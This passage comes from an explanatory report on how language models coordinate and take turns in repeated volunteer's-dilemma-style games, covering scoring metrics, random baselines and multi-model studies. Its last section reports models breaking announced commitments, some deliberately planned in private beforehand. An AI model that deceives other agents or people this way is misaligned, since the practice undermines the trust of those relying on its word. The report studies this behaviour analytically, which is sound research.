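| One permanent volunteer | 20% | 100% | 55 | 80 |
| All five always volunteer | 100% | 68% | 92 | 67 |

Under both readings, a group in which everybody always volunteers scores 12 points more than a group that rotates perfectly, although its payoff is 250 points instead of 370. Its volunteer frequency is 100% instead of 20%, which raises the score by more than the lower payoff reduces it.

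The formula also limits what the published results can show about turn-taking. The other three quantities contribute at most 75 points, so a score above 80 requires a volunteer frequency above 20%. Nine of the eleven models scored above 80, so they must have volunteered more often than a rotation requires, which may have been sensible with partners who refused to help. Xie and colleagues do not give separate rates of volunteering or failure for this game. Their scores for some of the players, including separate scores for stated reasoning and messages, are as follows.

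| Player | Behaviour | Stated reasoning | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 90 | 87 | 85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| GPT-5 pro | 86 | 92 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 82 | 92 | 68 |
| People | 80 | 78 | 85 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 76 | 74 | 72 |
| Random choice | 50 | – | – |
| Never volunteers | 40 | – | – |

Most models scored at least as well as people on behaviour, but this comparison is flawed because a group that rotated perfectly, whether of people or models, could not score above 80. The 50 participants were also paid by the hour, which gave them less reason to care about points than pay based on results would have.

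The score for random choice is hard to interpret too. Five players who each volunteered half the time would score at least 58 by the formula in the table, but the published figure is 50. Random choice also gets exactly 50 in the eleven other games at the benchmark's two hardest levels. The mix of opponents may explain the difference in this game, but the identical scores suggest that 50 is a reference point rather than a measurement.

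The other two columns come from a language model judge, Claude Opus 4.5. It rates each rationale on features such as self-interest, planning and attention to what the other players may do. It also assigns each message to one of 15 categories, including promises, threats and appeals to norms, and rates its clarity, credibility, persuasiveness and consistency with the player's actions. In the volunteer's dilemma, Xie and colleagues look for talk of responsibility, expectations that others will act, and attempts to make them feel guilty.

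Reasoning models such as GPT-5 pro and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest reasoning scores but some of the lowest message scores. In a game where players need to agree on an order, good private reasoning helps less if the others cannot learn of the plan. Claude Opus 4.5, which gave the ratings, was also one of the models tested, so its ratings could be biased. Xie and colleagues compared them with those of three human experts on 200 episodes and found strong agreement and no significant favouritism toward any company's models. They also caution that a model's rationale may not reflect how it reached its choice.

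### What the cooperation rate leaves out

The M3-Bench score rises with volunteer frequency, which is the same as the cooperation rate. A six-round game between Ann, Ben and Cara, with B = 4 and c = 1.5, shows which other measures are needed. In each pattern below, the players volunteer in six of their 18 decisions, so the cooperation rate is always 33%.

| Pattern | Volunteers in rounds 1 to 6 | Failed rounds | Redundant volunteers | Ann, Ben, Cara | Group total |
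|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Ann, Ben, Cara, Ann, Ben, Cara | 0 | 0 | 21, 21, 21 | 63 |
| Permanent volunteer | Ann every time | 0 | 0 | 15, 24, 24 | 63 |
| Pairs | Ann and Ben in odd rounds, nobody in even rounds | 3 | 3 | 7.5, 7.5, 12 | 27 |
| Uneven order | Ann, Ann, Ben, Cara, Cara, Ben | 0 | 0 | 21, 21, 21 | 63 |

The pairs earn less than half as much as the other groups because their volunteering is badly timed. Two measures capture this. The provision rate, P, is the share of rounds with at least one volunteer. Redundancy, R, is the average number of volunteers per round beyond the first. Together they determine both the cooperation rate and the group's average total per round:

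cooperation rate = (P + R)/n

group total per round = (nB − c)P − cR.

In the example, the group total per round is 10.5P − 1.5R points. The pairs have P = 0.5 and R = 0.5, which gives 4.5 points per round, or 27 over six rounds. The other three patterns have P = 1 and R = 0.

Provision and redundancy are the same whether players rotate or one player always volunteers, so a third measure is needed for inequality. The simplest is the difference between the most and fewest times any player volunteers. It is 0 for the rotation and 6 for the permanent volunteer.

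Payoffs reveal unequal volunteering less clearly, because everyone gets the benefit. If Ann always volunteers, her payoff divided by Ben's is 1 − c/B, or 0.63 in the example. If volunteering cost 0.5 instead of 1.5, the ratio would be 0.88, so their payoffs would be almost equal even though Ann still did all the work.

The uneven order passes all of these tests, since each player volunteers twice, every round succeeds, and nobody volunteers redundantly. Its weakness is that it is irregular. If the game ended after three rounds, Ann would have volunteered twice and Cara not at all, whereas in a rotation no player is ever more than one turn ahead of another. A regular order also makes the next volunteer easy to predict, which matters when players cannot talk.

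### Perfect Alternation and the ALT metrics

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) develops a set of measures for this kind of regularity. Its standard is Perfect Alternation, in which each of n players has exactly one turn in every run of n consecutive rounds. With three players, this has to hold for rounds 1 to 3, 2 to 4, 3 to 5 and so on. The players can start in any order but must then repeat it, because if rounds 1 to 3 and rounds 2 to 4 both include all three players, whoever acted in round 1 must also act in round 4.

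The alternation (ALT) metrics give each of these overlapping windows a score and take the average. A game with T rounds has T − n + 1 windows, so the six-round example has four. Papadopoulos and colleagues offer six ways to score a window. One that suits the volunteer's dilemma is EALT, short for exclusive alternation:

window score = (w × f)/n².

Here w is the number of rounds in the window with exactly one volunteer, and f is the number of different players who volunteer at least once. In a rotation, both equal 3 in every window, so the score is 9/9 = 1. If the same player always volunteers alone, w = 3 but f = 1, so the score is 3/9, or about 0.33. The pairs never have a lone volunteer, so they score 0.

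In the uneven order, the first window (Ann, Ann, Ben) has w = 3 and f = 2 and scores 0.67. The second (Ann, Ben, Cara) scores 1. The last two each contain two different players and score 0.67, so the average is 0.75. EALT therefore distinguishes the uneven order from the rotation, which counting turns could not do.

The choice among the six metrics matters because Papadopoulos and colleagues designed them for a game in which agents want more turns, whereas players in a volunteer's dilemma want fewer. In their Honey-Jar Game, agents race toward a single jar of honey. An agent that arrives alone gets the full reward. If several arrive together, each gets a smaller reward, but if all the agents arrive together, nobody gets anything. The agents also keep moving until somebody arrives or 100 steps have passed, so there is less need for the metrics to account for rounds in which nobody acts.

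Failed rounds seriously distort their main metric, CALT (complete alternation). In each window, CALT divides the number of different players who act by the total number of turns they take, squares the result, and multiplies it by a factor that increases with the number of players who stay out of each round. Suppose one of three players volunteers in the first round of a window and nobody does in the next two. The squared fraction is 1 and the factor is (2 + 3 + 3)/6, so CALT gives the window 1.33, a higher score than Perfect Alternation. EALT gives it 1/9, or 0.11. EALT, reported with the provision rate, is therefore the better choice for the volunteer's dilemma.

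### Comparing scores with chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested their metrics on Q-learners rather than language models. Q-learners are simple programs that learn by trial and error, like the artificial agents that played the 80-cent game. The researchers trained groups of two to ten Q-learners for 1,000 to about 385,000 episodes and compared them with agents that chose at random.

The agents often did well on reward fairness, the lowest total reward in the group divided by the highest. Five agents that could remember the previous winner scored 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but their alternation scores were far below those of random agents. The table gives the results for agents with this memory.

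| Agents | CALT, Q-learners | CALT, random | EALT, Q-learners | EALT, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In all the settings that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried, the learners scored below random play on every alternation metric, with one small exception (a squared version of EALT with ten agents). Reward fairness was often high anyway, although it fell to 0.64 in one group of three. Agents that arrive together receive equal rewards, so they can end up with similar totals without ever taking turns.

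Random play also scored well on the older measures. Two random agents collected 82% of the available reward, and the one with fewer solo wins had 97% as many as the other. Neither figure shows coordination, because chance spreads wins fairly evenly over a long game. A random baseline is therefore needed to tell how much of a score reflects coordination.

The baseline has to match the size of the group. As the table shows, an EALT score of 0.3 would be well below chance for three agents in the Honey-Jar Game and well above it for ten. Papadopoulos and colleagues adjust for this with a coordination score:

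coordination score = (observed − random)/(1 − random).

A score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means Perfect Alternation. The random level also depends on the game, so the volunteer's dilemma needs its own baseline. If three players each volunteer independently with probability 1/3, they average 0.31 on EALT. The table shows the scores the formula gives for the six-round patterns with that baseline.

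| Pattern | EALT | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uneven order | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Permanent volunteer | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Pairs | 0.00 | −0.46 |

A group in which one player always volunteers scores barely better than chance on EALT, even though it never fails a round and earns as much as possible. EALT measures how well players share turns, and a group can be efficient without taking turns. This is another reason to report EALT alongside provision and inequality.

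Chance can also produce short stretches that look like a rotation. If three players each volunteer with probability 1/3, there is a 2% chance that each takes exactly one turn, alone, in any given three rounds. A 200-round game has 198 such windows, so about four of them will look like a perfect rotation by chance. A short example of turn-taking from a long transcript is therefore weak evidence of coordination. Six consecutive rounds of perfect rotation are much stronger evidence, since the chance of such a run starting at any given round is about 1 in 16,000.

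The comparison also depends on how often the random players volunteer. If a model volunteers 80% of the time, a group of three copies rarely has a lone volunteer, and chance alone would give it an EALT score of only 0.09. A score of 0.2 would then show some coordination in the timing, although players who volunteered at random one third of the time would score higher. Experimenters can use a random baseline with the model's own volunteering rate to isolate timing, and one with the best random rate to judge overall success.

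Simple programs can also serve as baselines. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested two in the same environments as language models. In a public goods game, one program gave more when others gave more. Its contributions fell from 48% of its money to 7%, much as people's contributions decline over time. Ten of eleven language models did not show this decline. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the other program favoured choices that had earned high payoffs before. It cooperated in 42% of rounds, within the human range of 20% to 50%, while every language model fell outside that range. Because simple programs could produce human-like play under the same rules, the setup alone cannot explain why the language models did not.

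## Whether language models take turns

The simplest way to test whether a model can take turns is to pair it with a partner that already does. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues did this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. They used the repeated Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple chooses between opera and football. This game is a reasonable stand-in for the volunteer's dilemma because in both, somebody has to accept the worse role in every round, and the fair solution is to swap roles.

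### GPT-4 and a partner that alternates

In this version, a player earns 10 points when both choose that player's favourite event, 7 when both choose the other's favourite, and nothing when they choose differently. The prompt labelled the events Option J and Option F, and included the number of rounds (ten) and the results so far. GPT-4's partner was a short program that switched options every round, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred.

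GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so the two players matched in only five, which gave GPT-4 50 points and the program 35. If GPT-4 had followed the program's pattern, they would have matched every time and earned 85 points each, so always choosing its favourite was a mistake even for a selfish player. In a two-player volunteer's dilemma, the same behaviour would mean never volunteering, even when the partner predictably doesn't, and half of the rounds would have no volunteer.

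The wording of the prompt does not explain GPT-4's failure to alternate. The failure persisted when Akata and colleagues reordered and relabelled the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, and added a cover story about a cooking competition. When they changed GPT-4's payoffs to favour the other option, it chose that option every time.

GPT-4 could recognize the pattern, however. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict its partner's next choice, it was correct from round 5 onward, or from round 3 when they described the game as one between two other players. When the prompt made GPT-4 predict its partner's choice before making its own, it began to alternate in round 5. It matched its partner in 80% of rounds instead of 50%, which raised its total from 50 points to 71.

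With this prompt, GPT-4 followed a partner's pattern but did not start one. When two copies each predicted the other's move before choosing, they both chose the first player's preferred option in all ten rounds. That player earned 100 points and the other 70, much as in a volunteer's dilemma where one player always volunteers.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes and ten of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants expected to play with either a person or a program, but all of them played with GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, those who faced the version that predicted first matched its choice more often and scored about 0.74 points more per round. They were also more likely to think they were playing with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, their scores did not differ significantly. The matching rate does not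 show whether the pairs that matched more often took turns or whether GPT-4 simply gave way more often.

The GPT-4 result is old, although a 2026 survey, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still cites it. By February 2025, models already differed widely. In *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), pairs of players running on the same model played ten rounds with the same payoffs. All four models coordinated better as the game went on. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched almost perfectly and GPT-4o did moderately well, while Mistral Large often failed to match and Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to.

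Buscemi and colleagues recorded only whether the two players chose the same option. By that measure, a pair that chooses the opera in every round does as well as a pair that alternates between opera and football. Their averages also include players prompted to have a selfish personality, and coordination dropped sharply when such players took part. The results show that coordination varied by model, but not that any model took turns.

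### Switching together

Players can also alternate without taking turns. Suppose that Ann and Ben both volunteer in round 1, both hold back in round 2, and keep switching together. With this in-phase alternation, half of the rounds have a redundant volunteer and the other half fail because nobody volunteers. The players take turns only in antiphase alternation, where Ann volunteers in the odd rounds and Ben in the even ones.

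Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found a lot of in-phase alternation. They tested four small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5 7B, Granite 3.3 8B, Falcon 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Two copies of the same model played each other for ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In each round, each player chose A or B and received a payoff of 5, 3, 1 or 0. The four games assigned these payoffs to outcomes differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, A meant cooperating, and in Snowdrift it meant shovelling. In Stag Hunt, both players earn most by choosing A together, but a player who chooses A alone gets nothing. In Harmony, A is always the better choice.

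The prompts presented each game in six settings, such as business or international relations, and never named the game. Lorè and colleagues ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game and setting, with and without messages between the players, 19,200 pairs in total.

The main measure was the switching rate, the share of rounds after the first in which a player changed its action. A player that chose A with a fixed probability p each round would switch at a rate of 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Without messages, Qwen switched 94% of the time and Granite 92%, so they were following a pattern rather than choosing at random.

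In Snowdrift, both players switched after every round in 583 of 600 Qwen pairs. In 514 of those pairs, or 88%, they switched in phase, so that both shovelled in one round and neither did in the next. In the other 69, the players took turns. Both Granite players switched after every round in 526 of 599 pairs, and in 80% of those pairs they switched in phase.

These pairs may have been following a habit of not repeating the last action. If so, two copies that open with the same action would stay in phase for the rest of the game, while two that open differently would appear to take turns. Copies that chose the same opening action about 94% of the time would produce the share of in-phase pairs seen in Qwen. Lorè and colleagues say that such a habit would fit their data, but they did not test it.

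They could rule out one alternative, that each player was copying its partner's last action. Two players who did this after the same opening would never switch. The results in Harmony also suggest a habit rather than a strategy. Both Qwen players alternated perfectly in 591 of 600 pairs there, although choosing A every time would have given them much higher payoffs.

High switching rates are therefore poor evidence of turn-taking. The alternation metrics described earlier avoid this problem because they are based on the whole group's actions in each round.

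Snowdrift can also show only a limited amount about the volunteer's dilemma. The table gives each player's average payoff per round, where "acting" means shovelling in Snowdrift and volunteering in the volunteer's dilemma.

| Pattern for two players | Snowdrift (payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0) | Volunteer's dilemma (B = 4, c = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both always act | 3 | 2.5 |
| Both alternate in phase | 1.5 | 1.25 |
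| They take turns | 3 | 3.25 |

In this Snowdrift game, taking turns gives the same payoff as shovelling together every round, and shovelling together is easier to arrange. Qwen and Granite therefore made no mistake by not taking turns. Their mistake was alternating in phase, which earned half as much as either of those patterns and would be just as harmful in the volunteer's dilemma. In that game, taking turns is strictly better than volunteering together every round, by half the cost of volunteering per player per round.

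### What messages changed

In half of the games, each player sent a non-binding, one-sentence message before choosing, and neither saw the other's message until both had written one. The messages cut switching from 63.8% to 18.9%, averaged over all four models and games. The table gives the rates for Snowdrift.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% | 12.6% |
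| Granite 3.3 8B | 98.5% | 19.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.8% | 25.8% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 42.5% | 30.3% |

Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and increased it in five. All five increases involved Gemma or Falcon in the social or team settings.

The players did not use their messages to arrange turns. Averaged over the four models, both players shovelled in 48% of Snowdrift rounds without messages and 75% with them. The share of rounds with exactly one shoveller, which turn-taking requires, fell from 27% to 18%. The players' average payoff rose from 2.2 to 2.8, because a second shoveller wastes nothing in Snowdrift. In the volunteer's dilemma, the same change would mean fewer failed rounds but many more redundant volunteers.

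Some of the effect did not depend on the messages' content. Lorè and colleagues replayed Qwen's decisions with the partner's message removed or replaced, and calculated its expected switching, or how often its choices would change from one round to the next. A real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message. A few irrelevant sentences, beginning "The sky is blue", lowered it by 7.4 points when the prompt labelled them as unrelated text, but raised it by 8.2 points when the prompt presented them as a message from the partner.

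Lorè and colleagues also identified a component of Qwen's internal activity that differed between messages about mutual benefit and messages about personal gain. When they removed it during the prisoner's dilemma, at the layer where this had the most effect, switching rose from 6% to 70%. Qwen's confidence in each choice remained high, so it had returned to alternating rather than begun to choose at random. They didn't test removing an arbitrary component of the same size, so the result doesn't show that the effect is specific to this component.

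All four models are small, and none was trained to reason at length before answering. Lorè and colleagues leave open whether larger models would behave the same way.

### Why copies collide

Identical copies of a model are prone to making the same choice in the same round because they receive the same prompt and tend to reason in the same way. If Ann and Ben are copies, and Ann concludes that Ben will probably volunteer, Ben is likely to conclude the same about Ann, and then neither volunteers. After the failed round, both may try to make up for it by volunteering in the next one.

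Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Scene* (2026) with two copies of Qwen3.5-35B. The copies had ten steps to collect eight targets, and they chose at the same time without exchanging messages. In one version, they collected a target only if exactly one of them chose it, and in the other, both had to choose it. With a standard prompt, the copies finished 40.7% of the tasks in the first version and 96.7% in the second. They shared a goal, so selfishness cannot explain the difference.

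Asking each copy to predict the other raised the success rate to 72.7% when the copies had to split up, but lowered it to 86.7% when they had to meet. Yuan and colleagues found that the predictions were right more than 90% of the time when the copies had to meet, but only about 30% of the time when they had to split up. Prediction had worked better for GPT-4 because its partner followed a fixed pattern. A copy is harder to predict because it is also trying to predict its partner.

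Giving the copies different labels did not help by itself. At temperature 0, where chance plays almost no part, the copies never finished a splitting task with the standard prompt, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". Neither label was tied to particular targets. Yuan and colleagues then wrote a prompt instructing each copy to divide up the targets and take the part that goes with its label. The table shows how often copies given this prompt split up successfully.

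| Labels | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 12.7% | 11.3% |
| A0 and A1 | 92.7% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Leader and Follower | 100% | 99.3% | 99.3% |

The copies needed both a label and a rule for using it. Chance was a poor substitute, because copies that choose at random can separate in one step and collide in the next. Removing the randomness would not have helped. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) notes that in a simple game where two identical agents must act differently, agents without randomness provably miss the best payoff. In the repeated volunteer's dilemma, player numbers would serve as the labels and an expected order as the rule.

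Accidental differences between prompts can also lead copies to make different choices. When Yuan and colleagues showed one copy the list of targets in reverse order, success at splitting up rose from 40.7% to 94.7% with the standard prompt, and success at meeting fell from 96.7% to zero. Each copy was probably choosing a target near the top of its own list. Experimenters who see two copies divide the work should therefore check for differences between their prompts before crediting them with a strategy.

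Using different models does not remove the problem, because they often choose the same answers too. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, an informal experiment, five models from different companies tried to match one another's answers to 75 short prompts. All five chose 7 as "a number between 1 and 10", but they often differed on other prompts. GPT-5, which did best, matched an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt. Yuan and colleagues found that mixing models helped modestly. With the standard prompt, pairing Qwen3.5-35B with Google's Gemma-4-26B raised the success rate at splitting up from 40.7% to 53.3%.

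### Competing for a scarce resource

Players that act too often can produce collisions that look like the result of identical reasoning. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had groups of three or four models decide each round whether to request a resource that only one or two of them could use. In the four-player game with room for two, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Four players who each decided by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

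Mori and Johnson suggest that the more capable models did worse because they reasoned alike and acted together. They also caution that the two groups may have differed in other ways, including the personalities assigned in the prompts. In three-player games where the resource had room for one player, groups of "optimists" overloaded it in 89% of rounds. Groups of "risk-averse" players did so in 25%, about the same as players who each made a request at random one third of the time.

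The optimists' actions were also almost uncorrelated from one round to the next, which does not fit the idea that they moved together. Three players who each independently make a request 80% of the time would overload the resource in about 90% of rounds, so the optimists' high request rate is enough to explain their result. Similarly, players who volunteer too often in a volunteer's dilemma will produce redundant volunteers whether or not they reason alike.

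The players showed little sign of taking turns in these games, which lasted 30 to 100 rounds. Mori and Johnson sorted the 154 players into three types by their behaviour. Almost half made a request in about 85% of rounds on average, and a quarter did so in only 20%. This last group went an average of 73.5 consecutive rounds without getting the resource, whereas a rotation would have given everyone regular access.

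### Does it help to know that the partner is a copy?

Players who know that they are copies have grounds for the superrational reasoning described earlier. That reasoning can justify cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint outcome has both players doing the same thing, but it does not determine which of the players should act in a volunteer's dilemma.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) measured how a model's cooperation changed with what it was told about its partner in a 20-round public goods game. Two players each received 10 points per round and decided how much to put into a shared pot. Some prompts described the partner as "another AI agent", and others gave the partner the model's own name. The second description was false, because GPT-4o was playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3.

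The effect depended on the rest of the prompt. When both models were told to prioritize the common good, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 points less per round if told it was playing itself, and Sonnet 4 contributed 0.4 points less. When one model was told to be selfish and the other was given no such guidance, both contributed 2.1 to 3.0 points more if told they were playing themselves. Long and Teplica then reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules every round and no longer asked for reasons. In the same pairings, both models now contributed slightly less when told they were playing themselves. Telling a model who its partner is can therefore change how much it contributes, but the direction of the change varies too much to predict how often the model would volunteer.

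In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that this knowledge can make coordination worse. In their Cat & Dog game, Alice sees an animal and Bob has to guess which it is. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a light on or off for free, but the two have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal, which guarantees a total of 5.

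As Alice, GPT-5.2 chose this safe option about 75% of the time, but this fell to about 5% when the prompt added that Bob was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then turned on the light whichever animal it saw, as if a copy would understand the signal, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal. Copies that rely on an "obvious" order of volunteers could fail in the same way, with each expecting the other to go first.

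Newer models gave mixed results. With more reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

### Evidence from newer models

Some newer models can act differently from their copies. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 13 models played single-round games after learning that their partner was the same model. A score of 1 was the best possible joint result, 0 matched the worst equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, and −1 was the worst possible joint result. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in Chicken and in an anti-coordination game, where both players gain by choosing different actions. Several smaller models scored below −0.5 in the anti-coordination game because both copies kept making the same choice.

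Sinishaw and colleagues attribute those failures to the lack of any signal distinguishing the copies. This cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-5.6 Luna would have faced the same obstacle. By the earlier calculation, two players who choose independently with the same probabilities make different choices at most half the time. Luna's score near 1 therefore suggests that its copies had some way to distinguish themselves. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, and a stronger model may have used those roles even if a weaker one did not.

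GPT-5.6 Luna scored lower in the Battle of the Sexes, between 0.47 and 0.60. Sinishaw and colleagues also included a "best shot" game for four to six players in two teams, which resembles the volunteer's dilemma because one player's high effort can benefit everyone. They tested only smaller models on it because of cost. None of these models scored above 0 when the players had two actions.

There is also evidence that independent runs of a recent model can arrive at compatible conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on limited hints from each other. In three-player games, its programs averaged 20.23 out of 25 with copies of themselves, 20.19 with programs from other runs, and only 11.94 with a bot that followed different conventions. However, Hanabi's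 rules fix the turn order, so the programs did not need a convention for who should act.

No study found by early December 2026 directly measures whether that year's leading models take turns in a repeated volunteer's dilemma, Chicken or Battle of the Sexes. Xie and colleagues come closest with M3-Bench, but its combined score does not measure turn-taking separately. *When Agents Lie* (2026) uses a ten-round volunteer's dilemma to study broken commitments.

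GPT-5.6 Luna's results suggest that a strong model could reach a round in which exactly one player volunteers, which is the hardest part of a two-player volunteer's dilemma. The players would then have to swap roles to take turns. They could just as easily keep the same roles, as the two copies of GPT-4 did when each predicted the other's choice.

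## Promises to volunteer and whether models keep them

Players who can talk can settle more directly who volunteers. If Ann says "I'll do it this time" and the others believe her, they can all hold back, leaving exactly one volunteer. In the two-player games that Lorè and colleagues ran, messages made the models' play steadier but did not lead them to take turns.

Two studies test announcements in the volunteer's dilemma itself. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* covers a single round, and *When Agents Lie* covers ten rounds with five players. Both use the dollar payoffs given earlier: $0 for volunteering, $1 for free-riding and −$5 each if nobody volunteers. A group of five earns $4 in a round with one volunteer, nothing if all five volunteer, and −$25 if nobody does.

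### When an offer is believable

Suppose that Ann offers to volunteer, and the other four believe her and hold back. Ann gets $0 if she keeps her word, but if she breaks it, she and the others each lose $5. She therefore has no reason to make a false offer or to break a sincere one.

A refusal to volunteer is less believable than a promise to do so. If Ann says she won't volunteer and the others believe her, one of them may volunteer instead, and then she gets $1. She therefore wants them to believe her whether or not she plans to volunteer.

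Announcements like these are called cheap talk because making one neither lowers a player's payoff nor binds the player. *The efficacy of cheap talk in collective action problems* finds that such talk is least credible when every contribution makes a project more valuable, since each participant then wants to say whatever will make the others give most. Talk can help when extra contributions may be worthless, as in the volunteer's dilemma, because everyone wants to avoid wasted effort.

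Even so, the players don't have to believe one another. If they all ignore announcements, nobody has a reason to announce truthfully, and the game is the same as it would be without talk. Offers are also less reliable when more than one player makes them. If Ann and Ben both offer, each can gain a dollar by leaving the job to the other.

The more players offer to volunteer, the less Ann needs to trust each one before holding back. With these payoffs, she does better by holding back only if the chance that somebody else volunteers is above five in six, or 83%. If only Ben has offered, she needs to be at least that sure he will keep his offer. If two others have offered and each keeps the offer independently with the same probability, that probability needs to be 59%. With four others, it needs to be 36%.

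If announcements were binding and the players spoke in a fixed order, the first four would refuse to volunteer, knowing that the fifth would rather volunteer than lose $5. The same player would then volunteer in every round unless the experimenters rotated the speaking order.

People respond to non-binding announcements. Feldhaus and Stauf (2015), in *More than words*, let one player in a volunteer's dilemma say whether she intended to volunteer. The message changed what both she and the others did and made the group more efficient. In a game where players contributed one after another, *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation* (2011) found that a first player's non-binding announcement raised contributions about as much as a binding commitment. The first players also announced more than they were willing to commit to.

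### A plan, an announcement and an action

*When Agents Lie* tested GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic and Llama 4 Maverick from Meta. In each round, every player first wrote a private plan stating what it intended to do, what it would announce and how it would react to the others. The players then announced their intentions in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, after seeing all five announcements, they chose their actions at the same time. The prompts told each player to maximize its own payout.

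After the round, each player saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. The player then wrote a sentence or two about every other player and rated each from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"). These notes and ratings went into the next round's planning prompt. The prompts didn't include a table of who had volunteered in which round, so a player trying to follow a rotation would have had to rely on its own brief notes.

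The researchers counted an announcement as broken when the player's action differed from it. They called the break premeditated if the player's private plan already included that action, though a written plan may not show how a model reached its choice. They ran 20 groups of each model, which gives 1,000 decisions per model in this game.

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
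| Announcements broken | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Share of breaks already in the private plan | 4.5% | 44% | 87% |
| Average payoff per round | −$0.73 | −$1.39 | −$0.38 |
| Failed rounds | 25% | 35% | 11% |
| Decisions to volunteer | 20% | 26% | 72% |

The last two rows are calculations from the published payoffs. A player can only get $0, $1 or −$5, so the average payoff in each round and the overall spread of payoffs almost completely determine the values in those rows.

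All three models did badly. A group whose members always volunteered would have averaged $0, and so would a group at the mixed equilibrium, where each player volunteers 36% of the time and no one volunteers in 11% of rounds. Taking turns perfectly would have earned each player an average of $0.80 per round.

Much of Claude's and Llama's loss came from the first round, in which all their groups failed. After that, Llama players volunteered 80% of the time and their groups failed in only about two of the remaining 180 rounds, but on average four of the five players volunteered when one was enough. Claude players volunteered 29% of the time after the first round, and their groups failed in 28% of those rounds.

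### Broken promises and useful adjustments

A player can help the group by not doing what they announced. Suppose Ann and Ben have both offered to volunteer and the other three players have refused. If everyone does as announced, the group earns $3. If Ann drops out and Ben still volunteers, the group earns $4, because Ann gains a dollar and nobody is worse off.

Suppose all five players say they won't volunteer. If they all keep their word, each loses $5. If Eve volunteers anyway, she gets $0 instead of −$5, and each of the others gets $1. Her announcement was false, but everyone is better off than if she had kept to it.

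In a third case, only Ann has offered to volunteer, the others rely on her, and she does nothing, so everyone loses $5, including Ann. This is what people usually mean by a broken promise, but the break rate counts all three cases alike.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* separates them by testing one decision at a time. The researchers assigned the model a public announcement instead of letting it choose one, told it how many of the other players had offered to volunteer, and then asked for its actual choice. With five players, there are ten possible situations, because the model has either offered or refused, and between zero and four others have offered. The researchers asked about each situation five times and used the most common answer.

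A player who trusts the other players' announcements and takes the most profitable action will break its own announcement in five of the ten situations. In four of them, both it and another player have offered to volunteer, so it drops out. In the fifth, nobody has offered, so it volunteers. The study classes both kinds of break as "win-win", since the player gains and the group still gets a volunteer. The table shows how nine models did in the ten situations.

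| Model | Announcements broken | Profitable breaks | Unprofitable breaks | Profitable breaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

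Three models always made the choice with the highest payoff, and each of them "lied" in half of the situations. Qwen3-30B "lied" least often, but in four situations it kept its announcement when breaking it would have raised its payoff and harmed nobody. In this game, a low rate of broken announcements can therefore be a sign of poor play, though these counts don't rule out that a model values keeping its word for its own sake.

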